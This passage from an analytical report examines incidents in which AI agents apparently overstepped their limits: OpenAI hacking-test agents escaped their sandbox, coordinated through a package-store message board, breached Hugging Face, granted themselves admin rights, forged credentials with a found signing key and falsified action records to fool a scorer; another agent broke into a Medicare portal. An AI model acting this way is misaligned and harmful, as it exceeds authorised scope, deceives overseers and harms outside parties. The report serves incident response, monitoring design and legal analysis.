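OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, that the models had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to ExploitGym. In its longer August account, OpenAI also described agents that tried to cheat by finding the solutions online.

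Wijk and colleagues found that the attack grew out of the effort to fool the scorer, and that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. They had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these 100, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. When the AI agents doing the analysis had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30.

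The two accounts overlap, since most of the 100 agents were labeled as having both aims. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. Still, their explanation fits the other facts better, because the agents could already calculate the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They would have had little use for an answer key, but a record of past attempts might have shown them what the scorer accepted.

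The difference matters for designing the next test. If the agents were looking for solutions, the obvious precaution is to keep solutions off the internet. But a plain description of the scoring might have removed their reason to go to Hugging Face if they were trying to get past a check that didn't exist. They would probably still have cheated by submitting the calculated flags, but that wouldn't have harmed anyone outside OpenAI.

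Neither motive involves a wish to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Many of the agents had only a vague idea of how the break-in would help. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers wrote in its reasoning that it might find hidden logs from earlier attempts at its task, and that it had enough budget to help other agents too.

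### What the agents wrote about their limits

In the transcripts that the investigators read in August, agents often wrote that they were doing something unintended. The investigators found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. This contradicts Fortune's suggestion in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added that its task was impossible, that its peers were taking part and that it should continue.

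This makes the case more serious than the break-ins during Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had told its models that everything around them was simulated, and they mostly interpreted the evidence to fit that claim. OpenAI's agents had a narrower instruction, and many of them correctly stated its limit just before crossing it.

The agents joined in partly because they treated one another as colleagues. They shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and 21 of the 100 cited helping their peers or the group as a reason for joining. Almost none tried to restrain the group. At least one declined to take part, writing that another agent's activity was malicious and should be avoided. A second agent kept using stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

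In another case, an agent found access to an email account and asked the board whether it could write to a researcher to request a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, or tricking people into giving access. That agent used the same name as the one that had found the 14 exposed credentials. If it was the same agent, it objected to the email during a break-in it had helped to start.

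No agent warned a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their actions, apparently to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. They did this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and every instance the investigators found was a small test.

### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited their examination to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the notes in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response was also outside their scope. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

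OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report and limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

They needed those models because nobody could read more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It once played down a deceptive act partly because the board had approved it. The investigators therefore worry that their account is too charitable to the agents.

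The basic counts are more reliable than the findings about motive. The number of messages comes from the contents of the package store, and the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts to check that they had identified nearly all the agents responsible.

### The three conditions at each stage

OpenAI launched all of these agents, so for OpenAI they meet the first condition of the working definition, approval. The table applies the other two conditions, authority and direction, and shows what OpenAI's controls allowed.

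| Stage | Did OpenAI's controls allow it? | Was it within the agents' authority? | Who directed it? | Rogue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the assigned target through the specified flaw | Yes | Yes | OpenAI | No |
| Leaving notes in the package store in May | Yes, with an issued credential | No | No outsider or principal | Yes |
| Running the message board in July | Yes, with the access needed to install packages | No | No outsider or principal | Yes |
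| Leaving the sandbox for the internet | No | No | No outsider or principal | Yes |
| Entering Hugging Face | No | No | No outsider or principal | Yes |

The notes in May were probably outside the agents' authority, though the verdict is least certain here. OpenAI had put the agents in separate environments and issued the credential for a different purpose. But it had also taught its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it would be sensible for an employee who needed a file to leave a note in a shared folder. On their own, the notes would hardly deserve an investigation.

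OpenAI's conduct complicates the question further, because what it tolerated is evidence of what it authorised. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, and advised that nobody needed to stop the run. One could argue that OpenAI had come to accept the board.

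That argument is reasonable for the messages in June. It is much weaker for July, because OpenAI had already taken the old store offline and blocked the routes agents had used to gain control of it. OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand what the messages meant. Even if a company is happy for its agents to exchange notes, it has not agreed to a break-in at Hugging Face.

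Who directed the agents is less clear than it appears in the table, because many were following orders from other agents. A quarter of the 100 agents in the motive analysis had joined at least partly because another agent assigned them work or because the agents were dividing it up. Agents on the board could claim ownership of a job, put others on hold and veto a plan, and some treated the board as an authority that could approve their actions. None of these orders or approvals came from a principal, and like the planning agent in the earlier example, these agents could not give others authority they did not have.

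An outsider could in theory have posted orders too, because anyone able to write to the board could use any name. On 13 July, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. But the investigators' tracing suggests that agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Neither account points to a human intruder, and the attack would have happened without any outsider.

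OpenAI named one target and one permitted method, so its agents are a clearer example of rogue behaviour than those in Anthropic's tests, whose prompts set no such limit. Melanie Mitchell's objection that people ask a system to hack and it hacks still partly applies, since OpenAI asked for hacking and removed the filters.

### Two relations, one agent

For Hugging Face, the agents do not meet the definition's first condition, because the company never deployed them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion driven "end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". At that point, the company did not know which model was responsible or whether the attackers ran it themselves, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. For the people who had to stop it, this was an external attack in every respect that mattered,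 with stolen credentials and an unknown party on the company's servers.

So the agents were rogue and the attack was external. These descriptions are compatible because "rogue" describes an agent's relation to its operator and "external" describes its relation to the victim. Similarly, if a bank's night guard leaves his post and breaks into the jeweller's next door, the bank still employed him and the jeweller was still burgled.

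An agent can be rogue without being an outside intruder, and the reverse also happens. The coding agent that deleted the database at PocketOS was rogue, but it belonged to the company. In the GTG-1002 spying campaign, the break-ins were external, but Claude was carrying out its operators' wishes. The Hugging Face intrusion was both rogue and external, and an agent that restores a deleted line of tax code is neither.

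The July agents also attacked OpenAI, which allows something close to a controlled comparison. On 13 July, while some were still attacking Hugging Face, agents broke into OpenAI's package store again and gave themselves administrator rights. They had to exploit a flaw to do this, and they had no more authority for it than for the Hugging Face break-in. The agents were rogue in both attacks, but they were outside attackers only at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was their own operator.

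The earlier table, which sorted cases by whose goal an act served and whose access it used, was therefore too simple. It classed each act as either rogue behaviour or an external attack, which works when the agent's operator is also its victim. When the operator and the victim are different organisations, the same act needs a separate entry for each of them.

A good objection to this conclusion is that the incident resembles the Morris worm, a self-copying program released by a student in 1988 that disabled thousands of computers. Schneier asks how the two differ, and calls the worm another experiment that escaped the lab. Nobody thinks it useful to ask whether the worm was "rogue" towards its author. On this view, OpenAI's software attacked Hugging Face, and the word "rogue" mainly distances OpenAI from what its software did.

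The comparison with Morris's program is fair from the victim's side, since the agents' disobedience makes no difference to the victim, but it works less well from the operator's side. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, although he misjudged how fast it would spread. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face against their instructions, and an engineer who wants to prevent a repeat has to know that. If OpenAI had told them to do it, they would not have been rogue, and OpenAI would have been an ordinary attacker. Calling agents rogue does not settle whether their disobedience should reduce a company's liability.

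Another objection is that the incident may not have been an attack. An external attack needs someone outside the organisation to attempt it. OpenAI was outside Hugging Face but attempted nothing, and the agents that made the attempt may not count as "someone" because they are programs. A strict reader could say that Hugging Face had an accident, as if a neighbour's crane had fallen through its roof.

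Unlike a falling crane, the agents tried 17,600 things, most of which failed, and kept the ones that worked. They searched for credentials, tested them and changed their approach when Hugging Face's defences blocked them. It makes sense to count that as an attempt without deciding whether an agent has intentions in the human sense. Calling it an "external intrusion" instead of an "attack" would not change the argument.

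The line between insiders and outsiders was unclear even for Hugging Face. OpenAI was one of its customers, and the agents used working credentials that belonged to other users. Suppose OpenAI had given its agents a company account at Hugging Face to download public models, and they had used that account to reach private data. They would then have had valid access at both companies and exceeded their authority at both. Hugging Face could reasonably have called them insiders with respect to that account, although it had not deployed them and could not have switched them off.

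## What the distinction changes in detection and response

Whether an outside attacker or the company's own agent deletes a database, responders have to cut off access, save the logs and restore the data. One could therefore argue that they should ignore who did it. In July 2026, Hugging Face's staff locked out OpenAI's agents without knowing whose agents they were.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, issued by six government agencies, would partly support this view, since it advises organisations to handle agents within their existing cyber-security frameworks. The cause matters little in the first minutes of an emergency. Knight Capital lost a great deal of money because its staff looked for the cause before disconnecting the router.

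The cause of an incident matters more once the damage has stopped. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while developers train or test highly capable agents. The practices introduce the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies must now use in place of "AI". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a computer system or its information is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. The term excludes anything the operator or an adversary instructed the agent to do, including through prompt injection, so it closely matches the working definition of rogue behaviour. NIST may also split its main incident-response guide in two. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents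 involving AI, and the other would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions (MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

The table compares the main work at each stage.

| Stage | An outsider is attacking | The organisation's own agent is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Keep the attacker out | Limit what an agent already inside can do |
| Detection | Look for accounts in the wrong place or with the wrong rights | Compare the agent's actions with its task |
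| Containment | Block the intruder and replace stolen credentials | Stop every copy, and whatever launches new ones |
| Evidence | Reconstruct the break-in from system logs | Also keep the agent's prompts, model version and reasoning |
| Recovery | Restore the data and close the way in | Also change the task, instructions or model before restarting |

### Prevention

The first decision is whether a job needs an agent. OWASP's rule of "least agency" extends least privilege from access to autonomy, so an agent should get no more freedom to act on its own than the job requires. If a script can copy the sales figures every night, an agent that works out its own way of copying them adds risk for no benefit. The six agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Following this advice strictly would rule out much of what companies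 want agents for.

If the company deploys an agent, the agencies recommend giving it a separate identity with its own keys, keeping a register of approved agents, and having systems refuse any agent not on it. Separate keys avoid the confusion and disruption that shared keys cause. But an identity shows only which key was used, which may not be the agent's own. The agent at PocketOS used a key it had found in an unrelated file. NIST's ten principles for agent identity, published on 27 October, include separate identities and minimal, temporary access. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST acknowledges current technology does not fully meet all ten.

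Permissions should also be narrow and short-lived. The agencies want credentials that expire when the job is done, with extra rights only for the step that needs them. If the key at PocketOS had expired after its last use for web domains, it would not have worked when the agent found it. However, expiry does little to stop an agent from misusing a key during the job. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so even a key that lasted ten minutes would have left enough time.

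Some limits have to be enforced outside the model. A lock on Replit's live database would have been one such limit. But the software that enforces a limit can have flaws, as OpenAI's sandbox did. The October practices tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit such flaws. OpenAI now runs high-risk tests behind two independent layers of network isolation, so that a single flaw should not be enough for an agent to escape.

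Organisations can also require a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting important records. The six agencies want the system's designers to decide which actions need approval, because an agent that doesn't recognise a deletion as serious won't ask for it. The approver still relies on the information in the request. The agent at PocketOS guessed that its deletion would affect only the test environment, and a busy manager might well have approved a request to "delete an unused test volume". It would help if the hosting system, rather than the agent, added to the request what the volume contained and who was using it.

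Another model can do some of this reviewing. OpenAI's coding agent has an optional mode in which a second model checks any action that needs elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Those runs were full of dangerous actions, so the result doesn't show how often the reviewer would interrupt harmless work.

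### Detection and false alarms

A monitoring tool can detect a rogue agent by some of the same signs as a human intruder, such as scanning the network or collecting passwords. But when the agent does its damage with valid permissions and an ordinary command, the monitor has to compare the action with the task the agent was given, which is a much harder judgement.

The judgement is harder still because harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

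true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. At one minute per alarm, the company would need about 21 people working eight-hour days without a break to review them all, and each person would see a real alarm roughly every other day. They would probably stop reading carefully before the end of the first week.

The detector misses only one harmful action in 20, but harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one. For half of its alarms to be real, it must wrongly flag no more than about one in 105,000 harmless actions.

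The same arithmetic applies to outside attacks, but those often leave more distinctive signs. Few employees log in from an unfamiliar country and immediately start reading stored passwords, so an alarm for that combination will rarely be false. By contrast, a rogue agent's deletion may differ from a routine one only in what someone asked the agent to do.

One remedy is to check fewer actions. Suppose only 20,000 of the million actions delete data, change permissions or contact outside systems, and all 10 harmful ones are among them. The same detector would then raise about 200 false alarms a day, which two people could read in an afternoon. But the company has to guess beforehand which kinds of action to check. OpenAI's agents, for example, built their second message board by creating folders in a package store, which few people would have thought to check.

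Another remedy is to have a second detector check the first one's alarms. If it is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about 100 false alarms and nine real ones remain. A copy of the first detector may repeat most of the same mistakes.

After the July incident, OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It says the current system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI knew what to look for after the incident, and it does not give the system's false-alarm rate.

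### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion, and people looked at them. The difficulty was in recognising what they meant.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents getting onto the internet without permission. OpenAI does not explain why this led to no larger response. The notes may have looked harmless because agents had not broken into anything to post them. Researchers were also used to models finding odd ways to cheat in training. OpenAI has since concluded that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so the people who see it may not know whom to tell.

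The internet access is harder to excuse. Under the October practices, it would probably count as a control incident, or at least as a "near-miss", meaning an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which services answer. Intruders often do this to find their next target. OpenAI's staff correctly traced the sweep to agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test. They also found that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

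OpenAI gives no reason for that advice either, but a hacking test provides an innocent explanation for almost any sign of hacking. The staff seem to have been reassured when they traced the sweep to their own company's test, and they would probably have been more alarmed if they had traced it to an unknown computer. But agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before, and they kept them for more than a week.

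The store failed late on 4 July. The next day responders looked into the outage and found an unauthorised user account and scripts that let agents run commands on the store. This time they recognised a security breach. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the routes that agents had exploited and reported the flaw to the store's developer.

That response would have made sense against an outside attacker, who would have been left with no key and no known way in. But these agents were OpenAI's own, and on 7 July the company restarted its hacking tests, which launched new agents with new access and many of the same impossible tasks. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet. OpenAI had repaired the store without addressing why agents kept attacking it, partly because the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood what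 the messages meant.

Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July. OpenAI evidently thought it might be a victim, because it contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether any of OpenAI's own data was affected.

On 19 July another alert, about unusual requests involving user identities, led OpenAI's responders to an outside storage account that agents had been using. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in files preserved from that account and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first found the server name, so it is unclear whether the companies could have made the connection sooner.

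Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these events as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI admits that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but only in hindsight. That is a fair defence for 27 June if hacking tests often set off similar alerts that turn out to be harmless, but OpenAI does not report how often this happens. The defence is much weaker for 5 July, because by then responders had confirmed a serious breach and knew that agents were involved.

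In June, OpenAI staff needed a reason to stop a run. OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to severe alerts that staff cannot rule out. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is severe and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work.

The new rule would probably have helped on 19 July. About five and a half hours passed between that day's alert and the first attempts to stop the test. In that time, starting more than an hour after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine underneath the package store and created an administrator account. But the rule is workable only if severe alerts are rare, because a company with 10,000 false alarms a day would struggle to get work done.

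### Containment

Cancelling credentials is a standard first step against an intruder, and it also helps against an agent. In the early hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 sections of the package store that the agents had used for messages.

Cancelling credentials is not enough if the agent can get new ones. The day before, an agent running on a different OpenAI model had found material that earlier agents had left in the store, including a signing key, which a system uses to produce valid credentials. The agent used the key to make itself a new administrator credential.

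A human intruder with a signing key could do the same, and in both cases responders have to replace the key and remove whatever was left behind. But a human would have to return to use it, whereas OpenAI itself supplied the next agent, which ran on a different model in a separate test.

The operator can switch its agents off, which is a great advantage. In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends building in ways to interrupt or halt them. Stopping one agent on one laptop is simple, but stopping thousands requires knowing where they are all running and what launches new ones. OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything using the research model's family by 23 July, but six days later it found another saved version still in use. It is now building tools to find and stop tests across the company by type of agent or task.

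A company should therefore practise stopping all copies before an emergency. A drill might show that a scheduler restarts every agent a minute after an engineer stops it. It might also show that stopping an agent halfway through a job causes damage, for instance by leaving half of a price table in pounds and half in pence. Stopping an agent also cannot undo what it has already sent to other systems. For example, switching off Claude Mythos 5 would not have removed its malicious package from the 15 systems that had run it.

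The victim of another company's agent has no such switch. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, criticises the October practices for being written mainly for developers. It counts about 30 disclosed cases at four developers between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Mitiga would benefit if more companies saw themselves as potential victims, but the criticism is sound. Only the operator can take most of the measures that differ from those used against an outside attacker, and the victim must still respond as it would to any external attack.

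### Evidence

Responders should save the logs before they repair anything, whoever caused the damage. When the agent is their own, they can also save its prompt, exact model version, tool calls and written reasoning. They need these to replay the incident or to find out whether an outsider's hidden instructions caused it.

They must also make sure the agent could not edit the records. The six agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In one of their scenarios, a company gives an agent broad rights so that it can install security updates. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs," and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

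OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their records, but none of the attempts that the company observed changed the logs its graders and monitors used. This is a good argument for keeping those logs separate. However, the 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that agents used those credentials, but a monitor is not necessarily out of their reach just because it is a separate product.

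Even a record that nobody can alter has limits. Brömme points out that a digital fingerprint can show that a record has not changed since someone stored it, but not that the record was true, or that the log is complete. A signature shows which key signed a record, but not whether the signer had authority to act. Brömme suggests a simple measure of coverage:

C = M / N

N is the number of events that should have left a record, and M is the number of those events with a valid record in the log. Suppose a database counted 200 deletions yesterday and the agent's log has valid records of 190. Then C is 0.95, and somebody should look for the other ten. N has to come from a source other than the agent's log, because if the company counted only the deletions in the log, N would be 190 and C would be 1.

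This is a good reason to use records kept by the system that receives the agent's commands. At PocketOS, for instance, the hosting company recorded the deletion itself. The TechRadar article argues that the October practices neglect such records, because the monitoring they describe covers the model, its harness, the machine and the network but not the systems that manage identities and access. It also recommends that companies keep access records for longer. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false murder tip that Claude had sent to the Philadelphia police. By then, a company that deletes its logs after 30 days could not have investigated it.

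Keeping all of an agent's logs creates problems. The six agencies note that these logs are large, repetitive and poorly structured, so important entries can be hard to find. The logs may also hold customers' private data, which makes them worth stealing.

### Recovery

Restoring a database from a backup works the same way whether an outside attacker or the company's own agent deleted it. After an outside attack, the company can close the attacker's way in and return to normal, although the attacker may try again. If its own agent deleted the database, returning everything to normal means restarting the same agent with the task and access that led to the deletion.

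Under the October practices, developers should therefore confirm that they have contained the problem before agents resume work (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after it discovered the breach of its package store. It was more careful after the Hugging Face intrusion. It kept ExploitGym off, did not automatically restart even lower-risk hacking tests, and now decides separately for each kind of work whether a model may run again.

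A company can also restore an earlier version of the agent that behaved well, and the six agencies recommend preparing to do so. This works if a recent change caused the problem. If the earlier version has the same fault but hasn't shown it yet, restoring it leaves the problem in place and gives people a false sense of safety.

Replaying the incident is a better check on a repair, provided the company runs enough replays. If an agent overstepped in 20% of replays before the repair, and the repair had no effect, the chance of 20 clean replays in a row would be about 1%, so that result is good evidence that the repair worked. But if an agent deletes the wrong folder once in 1,000 runs, the chance of 20 clean replays is 98% even without a repair, so they would show almost nothing. The company would need about 3,000 clean replays to bring that chance down to 5%.

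Few companies will replay every incident 3,000 times. They can instead restart the agent with less access than before and expand that access gradually as it completes more runs without problems. The six agencies advise the same gradual expansion for any new agent. During that period, companies should give the agent only work they can undo, since the fault may still be there.

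## Who is responsible when no outsider attacked

When a rogue agent does damage, there is no obvious person to blame, because nobody chose what it did. A human hacker would be to blame even if nobody ever caught him. Somebody still has to bear the cost of the incident, and the police may want to know whether anyone committed a crime. The Australian government faced this difficulty in September 2026, after it learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

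### The Medicare statistics portal

Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given an experimental internal model a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails tabled in parliament in November, dates the break-in to between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in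 San Francisco.

OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". The agent was therefore a rogue agent from OpenAI's perspective and an outside intruder from the perspective of Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, as in the Hugging Face case. The harm was small. The portal is separate from the systems that hold individual claims, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

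OpenAI discovered the break-in during a review after the Hugging Face intrusion. It had documented the break-in by 12 August and told Services Australia on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes his deputy, Richard Marles, as saying it "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken".

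OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the break-in was "not super-sophisticated" and the company's response was "not good enough", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review. It plans to create an AI safety regulator that can impose large penalties, and to introduce a bill in 2027. OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty for what happened in June. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026), citing ABC, reports that OpenAI probably committed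 no offence under current law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* omits the "probably", which makes the claim too strong because the police never investigated. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked him about it.

### Why computer-crime law fits badly

Laws against hacking assume a person who knows he should not be there. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". The act defines only the second phrase, as using authorised access to a computer to obtain or alter information that the user is not entitled to obtain or alter.

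In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided when a person "exceeds authorised access" to a computer. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. His login allowed the search, but his department's policy allowed it only for police work. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access. A person does so by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to him, but not by using files he is allowed to open, even if his purpose is forbidden. The majority compared this test to asking whether a gate is up or down, but did not decide whether written policies can count as gates or only technical barriers can.

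In this report's terms, the court's test is closer to permission than to authority, so much rogue behaviour falls outside this part of the act regardless of intent. The agent that disabled security updates had permission to change those settings, so its access was allowed under the test. The PocketOS agent is a harder case, because the key it used gave access to everything in the hosting account, but nobody had given the agent that key.

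The Medicare break-in would easily meet this part of the test. Albanese said there were blocks "telling the AI agent, 'no'", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the agent went around them. The requirement to act "intentionally" is harder to meet.

Australian and British law have the same difficulty. Australia's Criminal Code prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data, meaning data behind an access control. A prosecutor must prove that the accused intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires intent to gain access and knowledge that it is unauthorised. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent is not a legal person and cannot hold intent or knowledge,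 so the prosecutor has to prove that the person or company that deployed it had both.

### Whose intent could count

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that their instructions did not cover the attack. Such a statement from a human hacker would be close to a confession, but from an agent it has little direct legal use, because an agent cannot be a defendant and the law does not automatically attribute its thoughts to its operator.

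Whoever set the Medicare task presumably wanted a figure for spending on skin medicines. To convict that person, a prosecutor would have to show that they meant the agent to break in to get it, and no public evidence suggests they did.

The company is a more promising defendant. Under American federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, but this requires a guilty employee. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a prosecutor can instead establish a company's intent by proving that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. OpenAI had trained some of its models to be persistent, and in late May, about three weeks before the Medicare break-in, one of its teams had noticed agents getting onto the internet without permission. But one team's observation is weak evidence of a culture, and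 OpenAI would reply that it never tolerated break-ins at other organisations.

A company might be found to have intended its agent's rare break-ins if it runs the agent often enough. Under the Australian code, a person intends a result if he means to bring it about or is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Suppose a company knows that its research agent breaks into a website once in 1,000 tasks, and runs it on 10,000 tasks. It should expect about ten break-ins, and the chance of none is less than one in 20,000. A prosecutor could argue that the company was aware that break-ins would happen. The company would answer that it didn't know which sites or tasks would be involved, and that it hoped for no break-ins. The prosecutor's argument also depends on the company having measured the rate, so a company that never tested its agent would be harder to convict, which discourages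 testing.

One option in the Australian review is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would avoid the need to prove intent. A developer would be guilty if its model carried out "harmful conduct" that the developer had not made a reasonable effort to stop, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Britain's Bribery Act 2010 works similarly. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. But the person who paid the bribe has committed a crime in the ordinary sense. Because an AI agent can't do that, the Australian wording has to rely on the much vaguer term "harmful conduct".

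Much would then depend on what steps count as reasonable. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that preventing such hacks can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would have suited the hacking tests, but the Medicare agent was supposed to do research online. A more useful precaution would have been to limit it to reading public pages, or to stop it automatically when it began sending commands to a server.

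The offence is also further from becoming law than some headlines suggest. The review asks departments to "consider options", and Edison points out in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* that the government has not decided how much a company would have to know, or how negligent it would have to be, to commit it. The review's other option is criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the new safety rules. Such breaches would be easier to prove, since a prosecutor could show that a company had missed a reporting deadline without having to explain why its agent acted as it did.

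### Negligence, contract and product liability

A victim can sue for compensation even if no prosecutor can prove a crime, and most civil claims don't require that anyone intended the harm.

In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the company owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. American judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is reasonable if

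B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking into a website on each task, a break-in costs the victim £20,000 on average, and the company runs 10,000 tasks. The expected loss is £20,000. If a filter costing £5,000 would prevent nine in ten of these break-ins, it would save £18,000, so leaving it out looks negligent. Courts don't do this sum mechanically, and usually only the company has the logs needed to estimate P.

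The last requirement may be the hardest to meet. Courts in common-law countries are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, where nobody was injured and no property was damaged. Services Australia spent staff time on the investigation and took its portal offline, and much of the resulting loss may count as purely financial. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets some victims sue a violator, but it expressly bars claims for negligent software design.

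Contracts mostly help parties who already deal with each other. A company whose coding agent deletes its database can check what the supplier promised, but the supplier's terms often cap what it has to pay. A third party such as Services Australia may have no contract to sue under. Hugging Face is in a better position because OpenAI was a customer and may have broken Hugging Face's terms of use, though a court would first have to decide whether those terms covered what the agents did.

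Product liability doesn't require proof that the manufacturer was at fault. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows that it is likely.

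The directive covers destroyed data, so it could matter a good deal to someone whose agent deletes the family photographs. It would do little for most of the victims described so far. Only individuals can claim, and data used for professional purposes is excluded, so a company like PocketOS would get nothing under it, even in Europe. The Medicare agent ran on an experimental internal model, and the directive would not apply to that model if OpenAI never placed it on the market.

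### Dividing one loss among four parties

Several organisations can contribute to one accident. In August 2026, OpenAI described a case much like Claude Opus 4.7's. OpenAI's model exploited a real website during a hacking test run by Irregular, because of a mistakenly open network and a shared name.

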